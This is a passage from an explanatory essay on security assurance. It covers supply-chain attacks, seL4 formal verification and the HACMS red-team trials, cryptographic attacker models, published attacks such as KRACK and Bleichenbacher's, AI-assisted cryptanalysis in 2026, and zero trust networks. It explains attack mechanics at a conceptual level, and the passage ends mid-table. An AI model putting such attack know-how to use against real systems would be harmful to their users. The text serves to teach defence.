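A provenance record would have shown that a person, not an automated system, had made the XZ archive, but so many honest projects made theirs the same way that this might not have alarmed anyone. At SolarWinds the malicious code entered through the official build system, so an accurate record would have named that system. Santos-Grueiro leaves attackers who control the build process out of the threat model because they can publish with all the usual evidence.

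Provenance should do better against stolen accounts. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases, and it flagged 17. The attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of those, so the rule would reliably have stopped only two. In a wider count, only 17.5% of attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence to compare. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of popular packages, mostly because of a single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand.

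A much cruder measure, refusing to install anything less than a day old, would have done far better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because somebody usually notices them and the registry removes them within that time. The extra day matters little when companies take a median of 43 days to fix known flaws. The delay works only while others look at new releases first, and it would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for 33 days, or the SolarWinds attack.

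Requiring a second person to approve each release would have made the XZ attack harder. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from two of three independent parties, but says this might not have prevented the attack. Jia Tan already seemed to have help from several other accounts, and a patient attacker could try to supply the second signature as well. The rule would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack if the approvers had looked only at the source code, which was clean.

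Some defences would have worked without anyone identifying the attacker or the trick. Lins and colleagues recommend running third-party code in a sandbox, which would have kept the compression software away from the login process, but each project has to build its own sandbox and the effort deters most of them. Removing the connection between the two programs would have been simpler. After the attack, the OpenSSH developers began looking for a way to make the distributions' modification, which had created that connection, unnecessary.

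Some SolarWinds customers had installed the altered Orion software on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach its controllers. This isolation kept them safe even though they had foreseen nothing about the attack. Stuxnet's makers had planned for such isolation and put everything the worm needed on the USB drive that carried it.

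## Proofs of correctness for seL4 and the HACMS drones

Inside a single computer, the operating system's kernel provides isolation like that which protected some SolarWinds customers. It keeps programs away from each other's data, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, wrote an unusually small kernel, seL4, and set out to prove that it contained no programming errors. They completed the first proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 project's website.

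This kind of work is called formal verification. It involves stating mathematically what a program should do and proving that the code does it, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

### Covering every input at once

Suppose a drone must never fly above 120 metres. A small program receives the requested altitude as a whole number from 0 to 255 and passes an altitude to the flight controls. To leave a ten-metre margin, the programmer makes the program pass on the request if the request plus 10 is at most 120, and pass on 110 otherwise. A request for 100 goes through, and a request for 200 becomes 110.

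But if the program stores its sum in a single byte, the count starts again from 0 after 255. A request for 250 metres gives 260, which the computer stores as 4. Since 4 is less than 120, the program sends the drone to 250 metres. Ten of the 256 possible requests, those from 246 to 255, have this effect, and a programmer who tries a dozen ordinary values will miss them all.

The repair is to compare the request itself with 110. The proof that this works is short. The program passes on the request if it is at most 110 and passes on 110 otherwise, so the result is always at most 110.

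A patient tester could have tried all 256 requests, but the proof needs only two cases, and the same two would cover the 2^8000 possible inputs in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example. The proof also makes no assumptions about an attacker, so it holds equally for a typing mistake, a faulty radio and a brilliant thief. But it covers only the number that the program passes on, so if the drone's altimeter reads too low, the drone can still climb above 120 metres.

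### What the NICTA team proved

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel with 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. They wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, and proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

Klein and colleagues defined when a state of the real kernel matches a state of the specification. They then proved that, from any pair of matching states, every step the C code takes has a counterpart in the specification that leads to another matching pair. So if the two match at the start, they still match after any number of steps.

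Between requests, the model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access, so the proof covers every program that could run on the kernel, including malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request can overflow a buffer.

The proof exposed 144 defects in the code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and work on a second version of the kernel. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a vulnerability.

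A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification allows something dangerous. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports proofs that, under seL4's specification, a program on a correctly configured system can't alter data it has no permission to alter and can't learn another program's data without permission. The proof about altering data took about seven person-months, because the team could reason about the short specification and carry the result over to the code. The proof about learning data took about 41 person-months.

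The second proof also revealed several ways for information to pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues dealt with most of them by requiring the system to be configured in certain ways.

### A list of assumptions in place of attacks

A threat list for a kernel would include attacks such as buffer overflows and forged requests. The seL4 proofs instead cover all attacks within their model, known or unknown, and come with a list of what the model leaves out. Several of the attacks described earlier would have exploited those omissions.

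| Outside the proofs | What could get in |
|---|---|
| Faults in the hardware | Rowhammer |
| Timing, and traces left in caches | Spectre |
| Devices that write directly to memory (assumed to be off) | A malicious camera that overwrites another program's data |
| Boot code and hand-written assembly | An ordinary programming error |
| The compiler, until 2013 | Thompson's tampered compiler |

The team no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct once they proved that the finished machine code matches the C source. A compiler that secretly added instructions would make that proof fail. The timing gap was also known. Four years before Spectre was disclosed, Klein and colleagues wrote that seL4 had hidden channels that their theorem did not cover.

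People drew up this list too, and it can also be incomplete. Klein and colleagues describe an undocumented hardware feature that two programs could use to signal to each other. The proof would fail and expose the problem if the kernel read from that feature and passed on what it found, but it would succeed and leave the channel undetected if the kernel never touched the feature.

Even so, a list of assumptions is easier to keep complete than a list of attacks. The list of assumptions changes when the machine changes, but a new attack adds to it only if the attack breaks an unstated assumption of the model. Engineers can also examine each assumption separately.

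Klein and colleagues write that failed security proofs, "broken by novel exploits, litter the history of computer security". They say a proof can fail because its logic is wrong, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property it proves doesn't mean what its authors thought. Checking the proof by computer largely removes the first cause. Checking for the other two requires a test on a real system, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded one.

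### Six weeks with the source code

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes a threat model that gave attackers complete knowledge of the vehicles, including the source code, but no physical access. The model also assumed that the hardware was correct. The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

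Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, formed the red team with a penetration-testing firm and the University of Oxford. The team attacked the vehicles before the researchers had changed anything, and again at the end of each phase.

| Test | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vehicles | Documents and source code, for six weeks | Serious flaws in every vehicle |
| Quadcopter, phase 1 | The same | No break-in |
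| Both aircraft, phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the camera's software | No break-in by radio, and no escape from the camera's compartment |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems compromised, but safe flight |

In the first test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in mid-air, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account from the seL4 team, the red team could also have crashed the original Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

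For phase 2, the researchers put seL4 on the computer that handles communications and divided the computer into two compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary, unverified Linux. They gave the red team administrator's rights in the Linux compartment, as if a break-in there had already succeeded. In one test, the red team attacked from that compartment during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

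The USB stick in the 2017 flight represented a dishonest or careless maintenance worker, the kind of person who may have carried Stuxnet into an isolated plant. The researchers were confident enough to have a safety pilot on board. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON to try to take over the quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reported that none succeeded.

### What the red team still found

DARPA's online case study *HACMS* states that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), praises an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end.

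Both can be true because most of the remaining flaws lay outside the terms of the test. DARPA decided early to exclude many aspects of communications security, and the finished vehicles had weaknesses there. Non-expert users could also misunderstand what a verification tool guaranteed and build something insecure with it.

Flaws in the specifications are more troubling. The researchers had added a "geofence", software that stops an aircraft from leaving a set area, and Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the Little Bird's version was correct. The red team still got one of the air vehicles to violate its geofence, but Draper Laboratory doesn't say which one. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Both are examples of Klein and colleagues' third cause, a property that doesn't mean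 what the people who wrote it thought.

The red team was also not independent. Cofer (2018), writing for the builders, calls its members "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the builders could fix them in the next version. This improved the vehicles, but the final result is less informative than a single blind test would have been.

Failed attacks are good evidence that a system has no easy flaws, but only weak evidence that it has no subtle ones. If a red team has probability p of finding a particular flaw in six weeks, three independent teams will all miss it with probability (1 − p)³. That is 0.8% for a flaw with p = 0.8, but 73% for a flaw with p = 0.1. In HACMS the same team returned each time, so its failures were not independent.

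The comparison with the first test is more impressive, since a similar team, also given six weeks, had succeeded against every vehicle. But some of that improvement had little to do with proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and checking who was sending its commands would have been enough to stop the takeover. The phase 2 test is better evidence for seL4, because the attackers were already inside and only the kernel's separation held them back.

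The seL4 proof did not cover the whole aircraft. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the network software was ordinary C, and the argument from the kernel's theorems to the vehicle's security was still informal. HACMS is a case of an explicit model holding against skilled attackers, but most of the reason to trust seL4's separation comes from the proof. The test mainly shows that the proof's assumptions were close enough to the truth for these vehicles.

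### Bugs in a verified compiler

CompCert, a C compiler, shows where flaws in verified software tend to be. Its author, Xavier Leroy, proved that the machine code it produces does what the C program does. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported on tests that fed randomly generated programs to various C compilers. According to Fisher and colleagues, the tests found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert.

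CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover, and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's group found none in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler they tested had bugs there. An attacker facing verified software would have good reason to look first at the code the proof doesn't cover and the assumptions it relies on.

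### The cost of proof

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the first proof, which has 200,000 lines, took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and methods, and Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take only six. In 2014 they put the cost of kernel and proof at $362 per line of code, while the industry's rule of thumb for a less demanding security certification is $1,000 per line.

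But changing verified code can take a lot of work. One new feature that altered less than 5% of seL4 took a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original effort, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Large programs would take too much work to verify at all. Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines is about 435 lines per person-year, so a program of a million lines would take around 2,300 person-years, even if the difficulty grew no faster than the length. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most software doesn't need such a proof. They would reserve it for software that other software depends on, such as kernels, compilers and encryption.

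In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that language models are becoming good at writing proofs, and that their mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Few other tasks have such a reliable safeguard against a model's errors.

If proofs became easy to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. An AI system could have proved that software met the faulty geofence specification as easily as a correct one, and a proof would still not cover hardware that behaves differently from the model.

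### Removing a whole attack class

For most of the quadcopter's new code, HACMS relied on a method that takes less work than proving correctness. The programmers wrote much of it in Ivory, a language whose compiler produces only memory-safe programs, in which memory corruption can't happen, so they didn't have to prove this for each program. A memory-safe language is a more general form of elspood's remedy for buffer overflows. It rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has found, but it doesn't show that a program is correct.

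Google has tried this on a much larger scale with Android, its phone operating system, by writing more and more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in 2024, in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. In 2025 Google reported a share below 20%. The yearly number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

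Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in the old. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. So once programmers stop adding unsafe code, the number of memory-safety flaws falls as people fix the old code.

Rust's protection is incomplete because programmers can switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". In 2025, Google caught a memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code shortly before release. Memory-safe languages also do not prevent missing permission checks, which were behind many of the 2025 zero-days.

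### Weird machines

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien offers a theory of why memory corruption is so useful to attackers. A programmer intends a program to be a machine with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. A flaw can put the real computer into a state the programmer never intended. The program keeps applying its rules, but they now do things that nobody designed, and the attacker's inputs work like instructions for a new computer. Dullien calls this a weird machine. One example is the iPhone attack in which the attackers built a small computer out of picture-decompression steps.

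In this theory, an exploit is a program for the weird machine, and the question is whether any such program can break the security rule. Dullien answers it for two versions of a tiny program that stores secrets and releases each one only to someone with the right password. The attacker may flip one bit of the program's memory at a moment they choose. One version links its records with pointers, which are stored memory addresses. Flipping a bit in a pointer can send the program to the wrong address, where it treats the attacker's data as its own records, and Dullien shows how to exploit this. The other version keeps its records in a plain table, and Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker almost no advantage over guessing passwords.

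The proof for the table covers every sequence of inputs, including ones that no human would think of, so a cleverer attacker does no better. But the proof assumes that the attacker can flip only one bit, and Rowhammer can flip many.

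## Cryptography and its attacker models

Cryptographers have used the approach of Dullien's proof for more than forty years. They specify the attacker's powers, such as reading every message on a network, rather than a list of attacks, and try to prove that nobody with those powers can succeed by any method.

### An attacker who controls the network

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message for Bob with his public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. This protects the message from someone who only listens. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) considered a much stronger attacker, the "saboteur", who can obtain any message on the network and is also an ordinary user whom others will talk to. The saboteur can block, alter and replay messages or send them under someone else's name. The model assumes perfect encryption, so the saboteur cannot break it.

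Suppose Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his key, and Bob confirms receipt by sending it back encrypted with hers. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name on the outside with the saboteur's, and forwards it. Bob follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with the saboteur's key, so the saboteur can read it. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this attack.

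A cautious designer might encrypt the secret twice, once before adding the name and once after. Like Yudkowsky's seven keys, the extra layer adds no safety, and Dolev and Yao showed that it makes the protocol insecure again. The saboteur packages Bob's reply to Alice as a new secret and sends it to her. Alice removes two layers of encryption and returns the contents encrypted for the saboteur. After two such exchanges, the saboteur has the original secret.

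Dolev and Yao proved that a protocol using only layers of encryption keeps its secret exactly when it meets two conditions. Its messages must always carry some encryption, and nobody may reply by decrypting something with their own private key without also encrypting with their own public key. Bob breaks the second condition in the simple protocol. If both conditions hold, no sequence of intercepted, altered and replayed messages will reveal the secret, so nobody has to list the sequences. For protocols that include names, they gave an efficient algorithm that determines whether the secret is safe.

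### A security game

Dolev and Yao took perfect encryption for granted. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had begun to define what good encryption is in the early 1980s, and cryptographers now usually write the definition as a game:

1. A referee creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts the first message for heads or the second for tails, and hands over the result.
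4. The attacker calculates for as long as the rules allow and guesses which message it was.

The attacker's score is the advantage:

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1.

An attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly, 1 if it is always right, and 0.02 if it is right 51% of the time. An encryption scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

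The game specifies no attack technique, yet it exposes a mistake that a designer could easily make. If a scheme always encrypts the same message to the same result, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key, check which result matches the referee's, and win every time. A secure scheme therefore has to use fresh randomness in each encryption. In a harder version of the game, called a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt anything except the result handed over in step 3.

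A typical proof shows how to turn any attacker that wins the game into a program that solves a well-known hard problem, such as factoring large numbers. This means no attacker can win unless that problem can be solved.

### AES and TLS 1.3

The most widely used cipher, AES, has no proof of security, and people trust it because attempts to break it have failed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it from 15 public entries in a three-year competition and made it a standard in 2001. The simplest attack on the version with the shortest key tries all 2^128 keys. The best published attack that beats this on the full cipher, which Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger presented in 2011, takes about 2^126.1 steps, making it less than four times faster. At a billion billion steps a second, it would take almost three trillion years.

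Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how much security margin remains. AES-128 scrambles the data in ten rounds. Attacks had reached seven rounds by 2000, and seven is still the limit.

TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, has a worse history. For two decades its designers released versions, others broke them, and the designers patched them. For version 1.3 they invited academics to analyse the drafts before release. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated prover to check a draft against a Dolev–Yao attacker. The draft included a proposed way for clients to log in later in a connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client, and the designers changed the protocol. The final version came out in 2018 after 28 drafts.

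The analysis missed one attack, called "Selfie," which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. It targets devices that share a secret key in advance. The attacker sends a device's own messages back to it, so the device connects to itself but treats the connection as one with its partner. The proofs had assumed that each shared key belonged to one client and one server, but some devices play both roles. Most web connections don't use such keys.

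### What the models left out

KRACK, the 2017 attack on Wi-Fi by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, also exploited a gap in how defenders had described their own devices. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The phone installs the key after the third message and sends the fourth. If the fourth gets lost, the router repeats the third. Many phones then installed the same key again and reset the counter that makes each packet's encryption different.

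An attacker can cause this on purpose by blocking the fourth message. With the counter reset, the phone scrambles two packets with the same stream of bits K:

(P1 ⊕ K) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ K) = P1 ⊕ P2,

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. K cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the first packet can read the second. Vanhoef and Piessens found that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack.

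Researchers had proved the exchange secure in 2005, and KRACK did not contradict their proof. They had shown that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and both remain true during the attack. The proof did not model when a device installs the key. The Dolev–Yao attacker could already block and replay messages, so giving it more powers would not have helped. The fix was to stop resetting the counter, and in 2020 Cremers and colleagues proved the patched exchange secure in a model that includes installation.

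Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack used web servers' error messages to recover secret session keys encrypted with RSA. Anyone who intercepts an RSA message can multiply it by a suitable number so that it decrypts to the original times a factor s of their choice. The format required the decrypted message to begin with two particular bytes, and many servers returned a different error if it didn't. About one random number in 65,000 begins that way. Each time the server accepted an altered message, the attacker learned that the secret times s lay in one narrow range. Roughly a million queries were enough to work out the secret without learning the server's private key.

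The game without decryption requests leaves out a server that reacts to what it decrypts. Cryptographers had defined the chosen-ciphertext version, which allows such requests, by 1991. The attack came seven years later, so it belonged to a known class that the simpler game omitted. The usual remedy was to make all the server's responses identical, but programmers kept getting it wrong. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of the flaw on more than a quarter of the hundred most popular websites. TLS 1.3 removed this use of RSA. Timing attacks had also bypassed proofs about RSA by using information that the game never gave the attacker.

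### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of two mathematicians who independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, objected to the idea of "provable security". In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), he and Alfred Menezes argued that the term overstates what the proofs establish. The proofs depend on unproved assumptions about hard problems and on models that may not match real systems, and some contain mistakes. Their best-known example of a mistaken proof concerns OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP with a proof in 1994. Industry standards had already adopted it when Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001. Others soon supplied a different proof that works for RSA.

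They also complain about the arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof turns any attacker into a factoring program that runs 2^40 times slower than the attacker. If factoring the number takes 2^80 steps, the proof guarantees only that the attack takes at least 2^40 steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. The scheme may still be safe, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical cryptographer, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the article, in circulation since 2004, rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about the field. A more useful answer is that a proof turns a vague claim into a precise one that others can attack. Shoup could find the hole in OAEP because Bellare and Rogaway had stated their claim precisely. But Koblitz and Menezes were right that users often hear "proved secure" and forget the conditions, as many must have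 done with Wi-Fi.

Recent work with AI systems adds evidence for the critics. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents attack published designs while a researcher judged the results. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital version of a sealed envelope, whose envelopes could be opened to show any message. Naskrecki traces each failure to the level just above the supporting assumption, meaning the attacks exploited faults in the designs without breaking the hard problems beneath them. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which models found a flaw in SpoC, an encryption scheme, and an error in the published proof for another, KINDI. Neither scheme is in general use.

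### Old mathematics and the fall of SIKE

The problem a cryptosystem assumes is hard can also turn out to be easy. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition for encryption that would resist quantum computers, which are expected to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone builds one large enough. It was based on maps between elliptic curves, an idea David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that found the key of the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

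The scheme required each user to publish some extra points on a curve. Castryck and Decru combined these points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The theorem had already been published when experts began their eleven years of examining the design, but few cryptographers knew it.

Almost nobody was relying on SIKE, because the competition existed to find such problems. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some web traffic in 2019, but combined it with X25519, an established elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

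### Factoring records and key lengths

RSA's security depends on how large a number people can factor, which makes it possible to forecast. In 2000 the mathematician Richard Brent fitted a curve to past records:

year = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6,

where D is the number of decimal digits. The table compares the curve with what happened.

| Size of number | Brent's curve | First public factorisation |
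|---|---|---|
| 768 bits (232 digits) | 2010 | December 2009 |
| 829 bits (250 digits) | 2012 | February 2020 |
| 862 bits (260 digits) | 2013 | 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits (270 digits) | 2014 | 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits (309 digits) | 2018 | None announced |

Brent's forecast was almost exact for a decade, but then it predicted much faster progress than occurred. Others made the same error. After researchers factored a 307-digit number of a special kind that is easier to factor, Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that they were closing in on 1,024-bit keys.

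The September records ended a pause of more than six years. Eric Lu announced the first, and John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of a key that long at 74 bits, the same as a cipher with 2^74 possible keys. Scientific American reported that Lu gave very few details of the method at the time. Nobody announced a larger factorisation during the pause, but larger ones may already have been possible.

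By the standard formula for the best factoring method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one.

NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys by the end of 2013. The deadline allowed for faster progress with the known method, whatever its source, but not for the discovery of a better one.

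### AI results in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme that had been in another NIST competition. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. For the small test version, recovering a key now takes about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, a reduction by a factor of 67 million. For the larger HAWK-512, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts the security at 108 bits or less instead of the intended 128, so an attack is still impractical. Birch reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

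The other attack was on seven-round AES-128. The Hacker News reported that it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack because the model removed a step that required guessing among 256 possibilities. Aumasson, a cryptographer, thinks it may matter more that the model found nothing against the full ten rounds.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards NIST issued in 2024 to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Both standards use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are infeasible. The panel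 expects the new attack to improve, but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards.

The most important result for deployed cryptography has the fewest public details. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to the new standards immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had found flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet traffic relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, and the new standards don't share them. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier schedules.

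Neither the companies nor the government named the affected schemes. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes them but not RSA or the larger 384-bit curve. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. US officials described no "immediate and widespread threat", which Valsorda thinks may mean that an attack is barely practical and very expensive.

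AI systems have found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though nobody has reported an attacker using one, and outsiders can't yet judge how serious they are. If Valsorda is right, the weaknesses affect X25519, the method that protected the 2019 SIKE traffic, and anyone who recorded that traffic may eventually be able to read it.

### Few operations, public designs and years of attack

Cryptographers can state an attacker's powers because the things they protect are small. Each full round of AES consists of four simple operations, and a complete description fits in a few pages. An attacker on the cipher itself can do little more than choose inputs and look at outputs. A company network, by contrast, has thousands of products and people, and new ones arrive every week. KRACK and Bleichenbacher's attack both exploited the interaction between a cipher or key and the surrounding software, and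 a description of either whole system would have been much longer.

Designers also publish everything except the keys, so anyone can attack a scheme before the public depends on it, and breaking one makes a cryptographer's reputation. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI write that under this custom, systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Few other defenders have the world's best experts attack their systems for years, unpaid, before anyone uses them.

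The custom also produced a replacement before anyone needed it. NIST began its competition in 2016 because of quantum computers, and the resulting standards appear to be unaffected by the weaknesses the AI models found. KAISER had blocked Meltdown by similar luck. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, one of the NIST standards, usually together with an older algorithm.

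But a cryptosystem's years without a break are evidence only about the attackers who tried. SIKE lasted eleven years until two people applied the right theorem, and elliptic curves had been studied for 41 years when the AI companies reported their findings. AES has now withstood at least one strong AI model as well as the human experts, which is some evidence that its security margin is real.

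## Zero trust and assumed breach

Defenders of company networks can't state an attacker's powers as precisely as cryptographers do, and many no longer expect to keep every attacker out. They assume an intruder is already inside, an approach known as assumed breach, and try to limit what that intruder can reach. Zero trust systems apply this assumption by checking every request for access, even from computers inside the network.

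### From Aurora to BeyondCorp

Most companies used to protect their networks at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and employees working elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that put their computers on the inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that this approach is weak because an attacker who gets past the edge can move around the internal network fairly easily.

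In mid-December 2009 Google detected intruders from China in its network, an attack now called Operation Aurora. Google reported in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. One of their main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but Google believed they had accessed only two accounts and seen only subject lines and account details. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group also looked for the login system's source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the place where companies kept the keys that protect login cookies.

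Google then rebuilt its security around a design called BeyondCorp, which treats the office network as no safer than the public internet and lets employees use internal applications from anywhere without a VPN. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) describe in *BeyondCorp* how Google assigns each device to a trust tier and sets a minimum tier for each application. A laptop that lacks a minor update drops to a middle tier. One that lacks a critical update can reach only the services needed to repair it, and a stolen laptop has no access.

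This works only if the company knows what devices it has. Google's inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Typing errors and parts swapped during repairs corrupted some of the records, and mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock out hundreds or thousands of employees. Google simulated the new rules on real traffic before enforcing them, and found that some services it had supposedly shut down were still running. Applications that could not meet the rules got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date.

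### NIST standards and the 2021 executive order

John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, and NIST turned the idea into a standard, Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The standard tells organisations to assume that an attacker is present and to encrypt all traffic, even between their own machines. A survey of the available products, done as part of the work, found them "not mature enough for widespread adoption".

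Nine months later, in May 2021, in the aftermath of the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022 the White House budget office set targets for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024.

A companion standard, volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160, covers how to build resilient systems, meaning ones that can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. One of its techniques is to rebuild servers regularly from a clean copy, which can remove an intruder nobody has noticed. Another is to run different products side by side, so that a single flaw does not disable them all.

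### One request through the system

Suppose a clerk at the bank opens the payments system on a work laptop. In a typical version of the NIST design, the request goes through six steps:

1. A small program on the laptop sends the request to the "policy administrator", which controls all connections.
2. The clerk proves their identity with a password and a physical security key.
3. The system looks up the laptop in the inventory and checks that it belongs to the bank, is encrypted and has the latest updates.
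4. The "policy engine" compares all this, along with the time, the location and the clerk's usual behaviour, with the rules for the payments system, and decides.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator opens an encrypted channel from this laptop to a gateway in front of the payments system. The channel leads nowhere else, and the personnel database would need a new request.
6. The system logs the decision and watches the session. It can demand a fresh login or cut the connection.

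Step 6 continues for as long as the clerk is connected. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to networks that NIST and partner companies built from commercial products, calls for assessing risk continuously throughout the session.

The rules in step 4 list what each person may do, and the system refuses everything else, so nobody has to foresee how an intruder got hold of the laptop. Yudkowsky's proposal for AI has the same structure, since it permits approved methods instead of forbidding dangerous ones.

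### An intruder with one stolen account

| The intruder | Old perimeter network | Zero trust network |
|---|---|---|
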